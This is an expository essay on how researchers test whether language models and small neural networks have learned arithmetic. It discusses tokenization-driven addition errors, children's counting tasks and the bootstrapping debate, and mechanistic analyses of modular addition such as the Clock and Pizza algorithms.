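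GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, as GPT-4's does, so a 13-digit number ends with a group of one digit. The results suggest that GPT-5 makes more mistakes on numbers with such short groups. Its accuracy can therefore rise from one length to the next because of how the numbers are tokenized, even if it adds them the same way. This wouldn't explain the plateau for Qwen2.5, which receives numbers one digit at a time.

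### What wrong answers have in common

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, and wrong answers often contain more information about a model's method than right ones. Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

The first is misalignment, in which one number is shifted by one or more places relative to the other. For 555,555 + 123,456, a model might add 5,555,550 and 123,456 and begin its answer with 567900. The researchers counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum of shifted numbers, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, which is the length of their tokens, while the Gemini models, which seem to process numbers one digit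 at a time, most often shifted it by one.

The second is a mistake over a borderline carry. In 142 + 253 = 395, the tens add up to 9 and nothing should carry, but a model that carries anyway will answer 495. In 142 + 263 = 405, the tens add up to 10, and a model that forgets the carry will answer 305. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this kind, while misalignment was more common for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

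Both patterns are evidence against these models simply recalling answers, since a stored answer would not be especially likely to be wrong at a borderline carry. The patterns also suggest different faults. In the misalignment example, the model correctly added the wrong numbers, so the fault is in how it read the problem, while a carry mistake occurs in the addition itself.

Bie and colleagues looked at sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, to see whether carry errors were slips or part of a fixed wrong rule. They assumed that a model makes a mistake at each borderline carry with the same probability, independently of the others. This assumption often came close to predicting where the first error occurred, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last carry.

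The result is consistent with a model that has roughly the right method and makes occasional mistakes. It doesn't prove this, because mistakes can look independent across different sums even if the model makes the same mistake every time it is given the same sum. Retesting the model several times on the sums it got wrong would help show whether its mistakes are occasional or consistent.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes borderline carries more precisely. The researchers gave the small model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, they combined the column totals to its right into a decimal. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the value for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The whole-number part, 1, is the correct carry. Mistakes were most common when this value was close to a whole number,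 where a small error in estimating it would change the carry.

Wen and colleagues attribute the mistakes to noise in the model's estimate. The limited lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues described would also produce mistakes near these boundaries, but in a different pattern. Suppose the tens add up to 19. A model that looks only one column ahead would treat 1.91 and 1.99 alike, because it doesn't use the units when it chooses the hundreds digit. A model with a noisy estimate should fail more often at 1.99. A tester could therefore compare the two explanations using only inputs and outputs.

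In GPT models from 2024 or earlier, mistakes also clustered at the edges of tokens. *Tokenization counts* found that 24 of the 25 wrong answers were off by one when commas made the digits group from the right. Without the commas, 53 of 56 were. In nearly all these cases, the wrong digit was the last one in an output token.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8 per cent right, and the larger Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 per cent. But when the 2B model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the 0.8B model. Wrong digits chosen at random would have the correct parity about 44 per cent of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

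The 2B model may therefore track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. A tester who measured only accuracy would miss this and rank the smaller model first. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, though they were also much less accurate. Bolton and colleagues propose looking inside the models to test their explanation, since other ways of combining partial products might produce the same pattern. They also tested the rule that Wen and colleagues found for addition, which fitted the multiplication mistakes worse than a constant error rate did.

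### Stating the rules and training on them

If a model failed only because it didn't know which method to use, telling it the method should help. Yan and colleagues wrote three prompts that explained column addition and gave worked examples with ordinary digits. A separate language model, Phi-4, judged the carrying to be correct in 74 per cent of Qwen2.5 7B's solutions without the rules and in an average of 45 per cent with them.

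The paper reports that stating rules consistently made performance worse, but the effect varied by model. Qwen1.5 7B fell from 47 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 11B each did slightly better with one of the three prompts. Asking the models to explain addition in their own words first made little difference to Qwen2.5 7B, improved Llama 3.2 11B's performance and made Qwen1.5 7B's much worse. These are small models, and longer prescribed working gives them more chances to make mistakes, so the results don't show that they had no rule for addition before the prompt supplied one.

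Gains from further training did not transfer between digits and letters. Training Qwen2.5 7B on sums in digits raised its score with digits from 83 to 97 per cent, but its score with letters fell from 0.6 per cent to zero. Training on letters raised the score with letters to 31 per cent and reduced the score with digits to zero. The model probably had not lost the ability to add, but it may have started answering sums in digits with letters, which would count as wrong.

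In an earlier experiment, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model had learned a rule for addition by controlling which sums it saw in training. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held back sums at random, the model got all of them right. When they held back the block of sums in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, the model did well near the edges of the block but failed in the middle, although it had seen more than 95 per cent of all the sums. The same happened with addition in base 9. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model relied on similar examples rather than a general rule.

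When GPT-2 was trained to write out its working, it became able to add 42 and 43, but not 47 and 48. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the block left out of training. The model seems to have learned to go through the columns in order but memorised what to do in each column as a separate fact, so it is not quite right to say either that it learned the rule or that it only memorised examples.

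Hu and colleagues also trained models to quote and follow a short program for addition at each step. After training on numbers of one to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91 per cent of nine-digit sums right, and GPT-3.5 got more than 95 per cent of twelve-digit sums right after only 100 examples. The models' remaining errors were mostly in simple operations, such as choosing the right instruction but removing two digits from a list instead of one. So written rules can help a model that has been trained to follow them, although just adding rules to a prompt often did not help the models that Yan and colleagues tested.

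The experiment with the missing block requires control over the training data. Someone who has only the finished model can't tell which sums it was trained on, and can't withhold any from training.

### Written working and calculators

A model that writes out its working can start with the units, note the carry and move left, so it doesn't have to predict a chain of carries before it writes the first digit. It may then avoid errors that affect its immediate answers, but make new ones in copying or in keeping the columns apart. The same model can in effect use two methods of addition, and testing one gives little evidence about the other.

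Training models to reason at length helped with new symbols. Llama 3.3 70B got 4 per cent of the letter sums right, and the distilled model based on it got 27 per cent, although it did slightly worse than Llama with digits. But writing more can also lower accuracy, as it did when Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B to state the sum so far after every step. Its accuracy on letter sums of one to three digits fell from 55 to 29 per cent.

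Letting the model use a calculating tool changes what the test measures even more. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program in Python, a language that adds whole numbers of any length exactly. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Python did the addition, so the score reflected the model's ability to recognise a sum, write a program and copy a number.

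Commercial products often use tools for large calculations, as Bolton and colleagues note, so a correct answer from such a product may not come from the network. To find out whether the model has learned arithmetic, the tester has to switch the tools off or record every use of them. A bank that wants to know whether the product will give correct totals should test it with the tools on.

### Competence and performance

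In psychology, a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. The letter sums may fall short of this because they also require a model to find entries in a long table and combine them over many columns, so a low score may not show an inability to add. Marking can also make scores too high. Bie and colleagues counted a response as correct if any number in it matched the answer, even if the model then gave a different final answer.

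Comparing tests that are meant to measure the same thing is one way to check their validity. GPT-4o scored 9.6 per cent on one test with new symbols and 94 per cent on another, so at least one of these tests measures something besides the ability to add in an unfamiliar notation.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and fatigue, so someone can understand addition and still slip in a long sum. Yan and colleagues treat the models' failures as failures of competence, but a defender of the models could reply that the prompts placed unusual demands on performance.

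This reply is somewhat persuasive because researchers rarely test people in the same way. Yan and colleagues compare the models with an expected human pattern but report no test of people. Few people could add two 100-digit numbers and give only the answer, starting with the leading digit. To conclude that models lack something people have, researchers should give both the same instructions, practice and writing materials, and mark their answers in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in scores may come from the conditions.

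Equal conditions don't always favour the model, though. In the test with letters, the models could write out their working. An adult with the table, a pencil and enough time would probably get most of those sums right, so the low scores are stronger evidence against the models than a comparison with mental arithmetic would suggest. Some conditions can't be made equal, since models have seen far more text than any person and receive numbers as tokens.

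The appeal to performance can also become an excuse for every failure unless its defenders name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. There is some evidence of this kind for GPT-4o and R1. Both scored 40 per cent when the symbols formed a misleading question, and at least 94 per cent on the same sums when the symbols were meaningless. Someone who blames GPT-5's mistakes on the way it groups digits could similarly predict that they will disappear when the same sums have a space between every two digits. If the mistakes remain, the grouping was not the cause.

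## Counting tests and the evidence from children

Psychologists who study how children learn numbers also infer what a child understands largely from what she does when given a task. Many of these tasks use toys or biscuits instead of written sums, so they test whether the child can apply numbers to things. A model can get every written sum right without showing that it can do this.

### The Give-N task

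In the Give-N task, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys from a pile and checks how many the child hands over. Many children can recite the numbers up to ten before they can do this reliably. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) draws on work by the psychologist Karen Wynn to explain that children often learn the meanings of "one" to "four" one at a time, so a child may succeed with "two" and fail with "three". Children who have learned "four" can usually manage larger numbers as well. Psychologists then call them cardinal-principle knowers, because they seem to understand that the last word of a count gives the number of things counted.

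In *How Counting Represents Number*, Sarnecka and Carey gave the task to 73 children aged two to four. Some succeeded with only a few of the number words they could recite, although they were good at the routine of counting. Others succeeded with every number tested. In one of their tasks about adding one, the experimenter put four frogs out of sight, added another, and asked whether there were now five or six. The results supported Sarnecka and Carey's view that only the children who had succeeded with every number understood how counting relates to the successor function, the rule that leads from each number to the next.

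In the Give-N task, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys. Psychologists often conclude that a child who passes no longer has a separate piece of knowledge for each number but a representation of the natural numbers in general. This conclusion goes well beyond the observed behaviour, since the child has only handed over a few toys.

### A number list that loops

*Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2006) challenged this step with a story about three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan. Both can recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. They notice that each of these words stands for one more object than the word before it, and infer that the same holds for the rest of the list. Many theories of how children learn numbers include an inference like this. Susan Carey's version is known as bootstrapping.

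Fran goes on to learn the usual words. Jan has a "diabolic parent" who teaches her to say "none" after "nine" and then start again. Jan says there are "none" on a plate of ten biscuits and "one" on a plate of eleven or twenty-one. She still follows the rule that the twins inferred, because she moves to the next word whenever someone adds a biscuit, but she is counting modulo 10.

In *Do children learn the integers by induction?* (2008), the same three psychologists gave Jan another list, which matches the usual one up to "nineteen" and then returns to "ten".

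| Biscuits on the plate | Fran's word | List that restarts after "nine" | List that returns to "ten" after "nineteen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | three | three | three |
| 9 | nine | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none | ten |
| 13 | thirteen | three | thirteen |
| 20 | twenty | none | ten |
| 21 | twenty-one | one | eleven |

Both of Jan's lists have finitely many numbers, so neither is isomorphic to the natural numbers. Each still allows a consistent form of addition that is commutative and associative. With the list that returns to "ten", Jan could get every sum below twenty right, but she would answer "ten" to 12 + 8.

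Give-N could easily fail to detect the list that restarts after "nine". In that list, "three" applies to 3, 13 or 23 toys. But if the pile holds only ten toys and the experimenter asks for numbers from one to nine, Jan will always hand over the right number. A larger pile, or a request to count ten toys, could reveal the difference.

Rips and colleagues distinguish this problem from Kripke's puzzle about quus. When the twins make their inference, neither has heard a word for the number after "nine". "The next number" therefore has no definite meaning for them beyond nine, and they aren't choosing between two ways of continuing. A language model, by contrast, gives some output for any sum it can take as input, so a tester may credit it with a rule for cases that its training never settled.

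Some real children come to believe on their own that the numbers loop. The 2008 paper reprints an interview with a child aged six years and two months, who thought that the numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then started again from zero. Told that there was also a million one hundred, the child replied, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't." The interviewer discovered this belief by asking what happens after the last number, whereas a test with toys would have needed more than a million of them to reveal it.

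### Margolis and Laurence's reply

Rips and colleagues argue that Dedekind's axioms would rule out the loops. If the first number never follows another, the list can't restart after "nine", and if different numbers have different successors, "ten" can't follow both "nine" and "nineteen". But a child who had grasped these axioms would already have the concept of natural numbers and would not need the inference from "one", "two" and "three".

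In *How to learn the natural numbers*, Margolis and Laurence (2008) reply that the story gives the twins the wrong starting point. Rips and colleagues say that "two" refers to "a property of collections containing two objects", but such collections have many properties, including containing either two or twelve objects. Margolis and Laurence think that children learn that "two" means exactly two by hearing it applied to pairs. Children next realise that the last word of a count gives the size of the collection, and only then infer that each word means exactly one more than the one before it. On this account, "four" can only mean four, so the child has no reason to expect "one" to apply to eleven things.

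They add that behaviour never completely settles what any word means. A child's use of "cat" is consistent with a rule that applies the word to chickens in Australia, yet we don't usually doubt that she means cats. Children also don't have to represent the axioms of arithmetic to think about numbers, just as people can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

Rips and colleagues answer that young children often revise the meanings of words. A child may use "shoe" only for shoes nobody is wearing and later extend it to all shoes. Jan could extend "one" to eleven things in the same way. They also argue that fixing the meanings of the small numbers isn't enough. In the list that returns to "ten", the words up to "nine" keep their usual meanings, but "ten" refers both to one more than nine and to one more than nineteen.

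Margolis and Laurence could object that this violates their rule, because "ten" would have to mean both ten and twenty. But to see the conflict, a child must know that adding an object to a collection always gives a new size. Rips and colleagues ask why she would believe this when she might more naturally suppose that things eventually run out. Margolis and Laurence suggest that children have an innate mechanism for detecting exact numbers up to three or four. Such a mechanism could explain how they understand "exactly one more", but not how they know that the process never ends.

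*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* reports a computer model that learns the correct number system while also considering loops like Jan's, and presents this as an answer to the charge that bootstrapping is circular. The success depends on the model's assumptions, so it shows that a learner could reject the loops, but not that children do so in the same way. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), Carey also rejects the contrast that Rips and colleagues draw between building number concepts up from early abilities and starting from general principles. She argues that some of the theories they criticise already combine the two.

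### When children extend the rule to every number

If children grasped the successor function when they first passed Give-N, they should soon be able to apply it to any number they can recite. Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues write in *Starting small* that most children in the United States can count collections by the age of three and a half, but many don't yet understand that adding one object means moving to the next number word. They often know that adding one to "five" gives "six" but can't say that adding one to "twenty-five" gives "twenty-six", even though they can recite both words in order.

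Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016) conclude in *To infinity and beyond* that children extend the successor function to all possible numbers only years after they learn to count. *Counting to Infinity* reports that many American children judge at about five and a half that numbers never end and that one can always add 1. These children also generally do well when an experimenter adds an object to a collection and asks for the new number. So for about two years, a child may pass Give-N without having a rule that covers every number.

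Other behavioural tests revealed this gap. Like GPT-2 in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the younger children had learned a general procedure but still relied on separate facts for some of its steps. A psychologist who used only Give-N would have overestimated what these children knew.

A child's answer that numbers never end is weak evidence on its own of what the child understands, even though it covers all numbers at once and a counting test cannot. The six-year-old who restarted after "million and ninety-nine" agreed that numbers "go on and on", but explained that this was because you start over again. The interviewer had to ask further questions to find out what the child meant. The same answer from a language model would be even weaker evidence, since its training text probably contains many statements that numbers never end.

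How a learner represents number words may affect how far the rule extends. *Understanding Infinity* compares two neural networks trained to give the next number for each number from 0 to 98. One has a separate input for every number, like a child who has memorised a list. The other represents numbers by their digits, like a child who has learned how number names are built. Learning that 26 follows 25 doesn't directly help the first network with 125, which has its own input, but the second can reuse what it has learned about a final 5.

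### Networks that had never added zero

Zeng and colleagues tested whether networks could extend arithmetic to a number they had never used in a sum. They trained the networks on 10,000 problems with two to four single digits joined by plus or minus signs, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. In these problems, 0 never appeared before the equals sign or as the whole answer, but it did appear at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, so the networks had some practice producing the symbol. The test problems all involved zero as a number, as in 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

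The main networks had the size and design of GPT-2, with 124 million adjustable weights. Some had first learned to predict ordinary English text, a step called language pretraining. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know whether language would help, because some psychologists think that words help children form new number concepts. To keep arithmetic out of the text, they removed passages with mathematical symbols and turned most numerals into words. The text could still have taught a network something about number words, possibly including "zero".

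None of the networks learned to handle zero, with or without language pretraining. Their accuracy on new problems without zero rose and levelled off, while accuracy on problems with zero never improved. Two larger models with about a billion weights each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed to handle zero after the researchers gave them new symbols for the digits and signs and trained them the same way.

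This resembles a deviant rule, because a tester who set only problems with positive digits would not have noticed the failure. But the two kinds of test problem are not equally informative. The problem 2 + 6 + 0 contains a symbol the network has never had to add, and a person who knew 0 only as the last digit of 10 or 20 might also be unsure what to do with it. In 3 − 3, every symbol is familiar, and the answer, 0, lies between numbers the network had already produced, since the training answers included both positive and negative numbers. Scoring the two kinds of problem separately would help distinguish unfamiliarity with a symbol from failure to extend subtraction.

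Adding some examples with zero to the training data helped considerably. With 64 examples, the network with language pretraining got more than 60 per cent of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90 per cent right. On average, language pretraining reduced the number of examples needed for the same accuracy by 48.5 per cent.

Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. Zero and nine were among the hardest digits and the middle digits were easier, although the paper's introduction describes zero as a special case. When they repeated the experiment in base 8, zero and seven were hardest. They suggest that a network can estimate how to use a missing 4 or 5 from the digits on either side, whereas 0 and 9 have fewer close neighbours. If so, part of the difficulty with zero comes from its position at the end of the range of digits rather than from the idea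 of nothing.

The failure doesn't clearly distinguish networks from people. According to Zeng and colleagues, the Babylonians used a symbol to mark an empty place in a numeral long before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628. Children don't have to invent zero, because other people teach it to them. A fairer comparison would give children and networks the same few examples and test how far each could generalise.

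### How human arithmetic differs from calculation

A machine that calculates perfectly may still not do arithmetic as people do. The philosopher Markus Pantsar points out in *Developing Artificial Human-Like Arithmetical Intelligence (and Why)* (2023) that an electronic calculator usually works in binary and uses the same method for every multiplication. Most people recall the answer to 9 × 9 but have to work out 11 × 11. People also use numbers in science and everyday life, and mathematicians are usually more interested in proving general theorems than in finding particular totals.

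Pantsar traces human arithmetic to two abilities that infants share with many animals. They can see at a glance how many objects there are, up to three or four, and they can estimate larger quantities, though less accurately as the quantities grow. He calls these abilities proto-arithmetical because they don't require exact number concepts. People develop arithmetic from them only through culture, and some cultures have never developed arithmetic or even number words. Pantsar therefore thinks researchers should study arithmetical competence as something people acquire within a particular culture, not as a universal human ability.

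The older abilities still affect adults who can calculate. People take longer to pick the larger of 4 and 5 than the larger of 4 and 9. They are also slower with 71 and 65 than with 79 and 65, although comparing the first digits would be enough in both cases. Response times can therefore provide evidence about a person's method that correct answers alone would not.

The same pattern of behaviour can have more than one cause. Psychologists have often attributed human estimation to an innate system specialised for approximate number. Pantsar describes work by Stoianov and Zorzi, who trained a general-purpose neural network on images of dots without any instruction to track their number. When comparing quantities, the network showed patterns similar to those of people and animals. Pantsar thinks this gives researchers a reason to reconsider the theory of an innate system, though he doesn't think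 it disproves the theory. The result also weakens any direct inference from a human-like pattern of answers to a particular mechanism.

Pantsar distinguishes simulating human behaviour from emulating the processes that produce it. A machine might reproduce every human delay and error by different means, and a calculator can add correctly without showing any of them. Human-like behaviour matters if we want to explain how people do arithmetic, but it would be too strict a general requirement for having learned arithmetic.

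### Counting by machines

A network can be taught to count without being taught to add. Pantsar reports an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a network learned to "touch" blobs in an image one after another and produce a number word for each. After 2,000 training trials, it could count up to six blobs almost perfectly, and with more training it could count further. Pantsar cautions that learning such a procedure doesn't necessarily mean acquiring number concepts, and the same is true of children. A network that counts to six has connected number words to objects in an image, but we learn little from this about whether it could work out 3 + 2 or recognise that there is a number after six.

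A language model might show the reverse pattern, adding long numbers correctly but miscounting the words in a list. A tester could check this with a version of Give-N, asking the model to print exactly seventeen animal names, and with the opposite task, asking how many animals a given list contains. Names would make better items than asterisks, because a tokenizer may combine several asterisks into one token. The tester should also decide whether the model may number the items as it goes, since this changes the task much as writing out the working changes a long sum.

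Success would connect the model's numerals to quantities in a text, but not yet to physical objects such as apples in a bowl. Song, Han and Goodman report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) that some researchers attribute weaknesses in models' basic cognitive skills to learning passively from text, without acting in the world as children do. Even if they are right, a model might not need vision to understand quantity. Pantsar cites evidence that blind people are better than sighted people at estimating quantities by touch and hearing.

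Samuels and Snyder distinguish three uses of "two": saying that there are two toys on a table, saying that two is an even number, and calling someone contestant number two. They argue that adults have several distinct but related concepts for each number word. If they are right, a model could do sums correctly without being able to use numbers to say how many things there are. Whether such a model had learned arithmetic would again depend on whether Frege was right to require that numbers be usable for counting.

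Like the earlier counting test with a camera, Give-N can expose a hidden copy only if some input or output bypasses the recoding. For example, if the machine that exchanges 3 and 5 had a robot arm that read its internal state directly, the machine would hand over five toys when asked for three. Passing the test also does not show whether the machine's number list loops beyond the largest collection tested.

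## Small networks trained on known algebraic structures

Outsiders rarely know which sums a commercial language model saw in training, and nobody can control everything a child hears about numbers. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small network from scratch on a single operation. Many choose addition modulo a prime, because the structure is finite and completely known. With the modulus 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so a tester can check them all. If every answer is right, the network can't be following a rule that departs from addition on untested sums, because it accepts no others. The test still leaves open how the network finds its answers and which isomorphic copy of the structure it uses.

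### Numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network used in language models) on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, not as digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

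The network can't have recalled the answers to sums that were missing from its training data, and it can't have relied only on reversing the sums it was trained on. If the training sums were a random 30 per cent of all sums, then for about 70 per cent of the remaining sums, the reversed version was missing from training too.

Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and found that the network places the numbers on circles. At frequency k, each number a is k × a steps around a circle of 113 steps. The network then adds two numbers by adding their angles.

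With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 2, the number 3 goes to step 6 and 5 goes to step 10, which is step 3 on a circle of seven steps. Adding steps 6 and 3 gives 9, which is step 2. The number at step 2 is 1, which equals 3 + 5 modulo 7.

The network stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines two angles α and β with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

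sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Step 6 has the cosine 0.62 and the sine −0.78, and step 3 has −0.90 and 0.43. The identities give −0.22 and 0.97, which is the point at step 2. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, known as a logit, which is highest for the answer whose point is closest to this one. For one frequency, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is 2πk divided by the modulus. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

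| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but with the modulus 113, the closest wrong answers at any one frequency score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

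The formula, with one adjustable weight for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, and the rest seems to be noise. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test sums, a measure of error in the predicted probabilities, fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

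Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would have done with only the five frequencies. This measure improved steadily while accuracy on unseen sums was still low, so a tester who looked only at answers would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general, although much of the method was already in place. Accuracy rose suddenly only later, as training removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism before it affects behaviour.

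### Which copy the network uses

Multiplication by 2 is an automorphism of addition modulo 7, so the circle at frequency 2 holds a relabelled copy of the structure, with the numbers in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Frequency 5 gives the same circle in the opposite direction, because 5 is −2 modulo 7. Each circle therefore corresponds to two automorphisms, which gives three circles for the six automorphisms modulo 7 and 56 circles for the 112 automorphisms modulo 113. The network used five of these 56 circles at once.

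Final answers can't show which circles a network uses, because every circle leads to the same sum, but the scores can reveal more. In the table, the closest wrong answers to 3 + 5 are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, but 4 and 5 at frequency 2. Nanda and colleagues found clear waves at the same five frequencies in the scores, so someone with the scores for every sum could have identified the circles without examining the network's internals. Even then, frequency 2 would look the same as frequency 5, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine.

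The training doesn't favour ordinary addition over the copy with 3 and 5 exchanged, either. If the researchers had swapped these two symbols throughout the data, the network should have learned the altered table just as easily, because it receives the numbers as unordered symbols and starts with random weights. It would form the same kinds of circles with two labels swapped. We would say that one network adds and the other computes ⊕ only because we already use the symbols for particular numbers.

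In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to compare networks. Networks trained from different random weights can learn different frequencies, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers therefore relist the numbers in the order they appear on each circle, so that every circle has frequency 1. They describe this as applying an isomorphism. After the change, hidden units from networks with different designs looked much the same. In effect, the researchers treat the choice between isomorphic copies as a detail of notation, as a structuralist about numbers would.

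### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks that place numbers on the same circles may still combine the angles differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, which learns how strongly to attend to each input, and the other kept these strengths constant. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy.

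Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard transformer used the method Nanda and colleagues had described. They call it the Clock because it adds angles the way we add hours on a clock face. The Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two numbers, and learned attention makes this possible.

Without learned attention, multiplication is harder for the network. According to Zhong and colleagues, it averages the two points instead, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. If the points have the angles α and β, their midpoint is

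cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network can compute the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At t = 30 degrees, for example, the values are 0.37 and 0.50. The midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, but doubling also removes this difference, because opposite directions become the same when their angles are doubled.

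The scores for a possible answer c at one frequency are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza has an extra factor that depends on a − b, the difference between the two numbers. The table gives the score for the right answer to four sums that all equal 1 modulo 7.

| Sum | Clock, any frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 | Pizza, frequency 3 |
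|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

At frequency 1, the numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre. The factor reduces all the scores for 2 + 6 by the same proportion. The right answer still scores highest, but its score is 0.22 and the next highest is 0.14, instead of 1 and 0.62. On a circle with 12 steps, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The midpoints therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10.

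The network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are far apart on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. Its accuracy was 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with all six. The Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent.

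### What the scores can show

Both networks always choose the right answer, so their answers alone don't reveal this difference, but a tester who records the scores can measure it without looking inside the networks. Zhong and colleagues use a measure called distance irrelevance, which compares the variation in the right answer's score among sums with the same a − b to its overall variation. A value near 0 means that a − b explains most of the variation. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

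Some systems reveal probabilities but not scores. A tester can still recover the scores in these formulas by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average logarithm over all possible answers, because the scores for each sum average zero. This network doesn't make the small errors that could reveal how the slide rule worked, but its confidence still provides evidence about its method.

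Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric function built by adding multiples of cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β contains the factor cos((α − β)/2). The pattern therefore doesn't distinguish the Pizza from other methods that add the coordinates of the two points. A later layer could also hide the pattern by making the network equally confident in its answer to every problem.

Many of the networks fit neither description neatly. Zhong and colleagues found a transition from the Pizza to the Clock as they gradually increased the role of learned attention, possibly with hybrids in between that use different methods on different circles. Only about 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, met their strict test for circular arrangements. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. They did not work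 out how these networks add.

### One method or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one general method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. A prime modulus can't be split into factors like this, but each circle narrows down the answer in a similar way. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answers 0, 1 and 2 score highest at frequency 1, and 1, 4 and 5 score highest at frequency 2, so 1 is the only answer in both groups.

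They prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies are likely to be enough for networks of this form, and that the number needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern for both prime and composite moduli. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are different implementations of the same overall algorithm.

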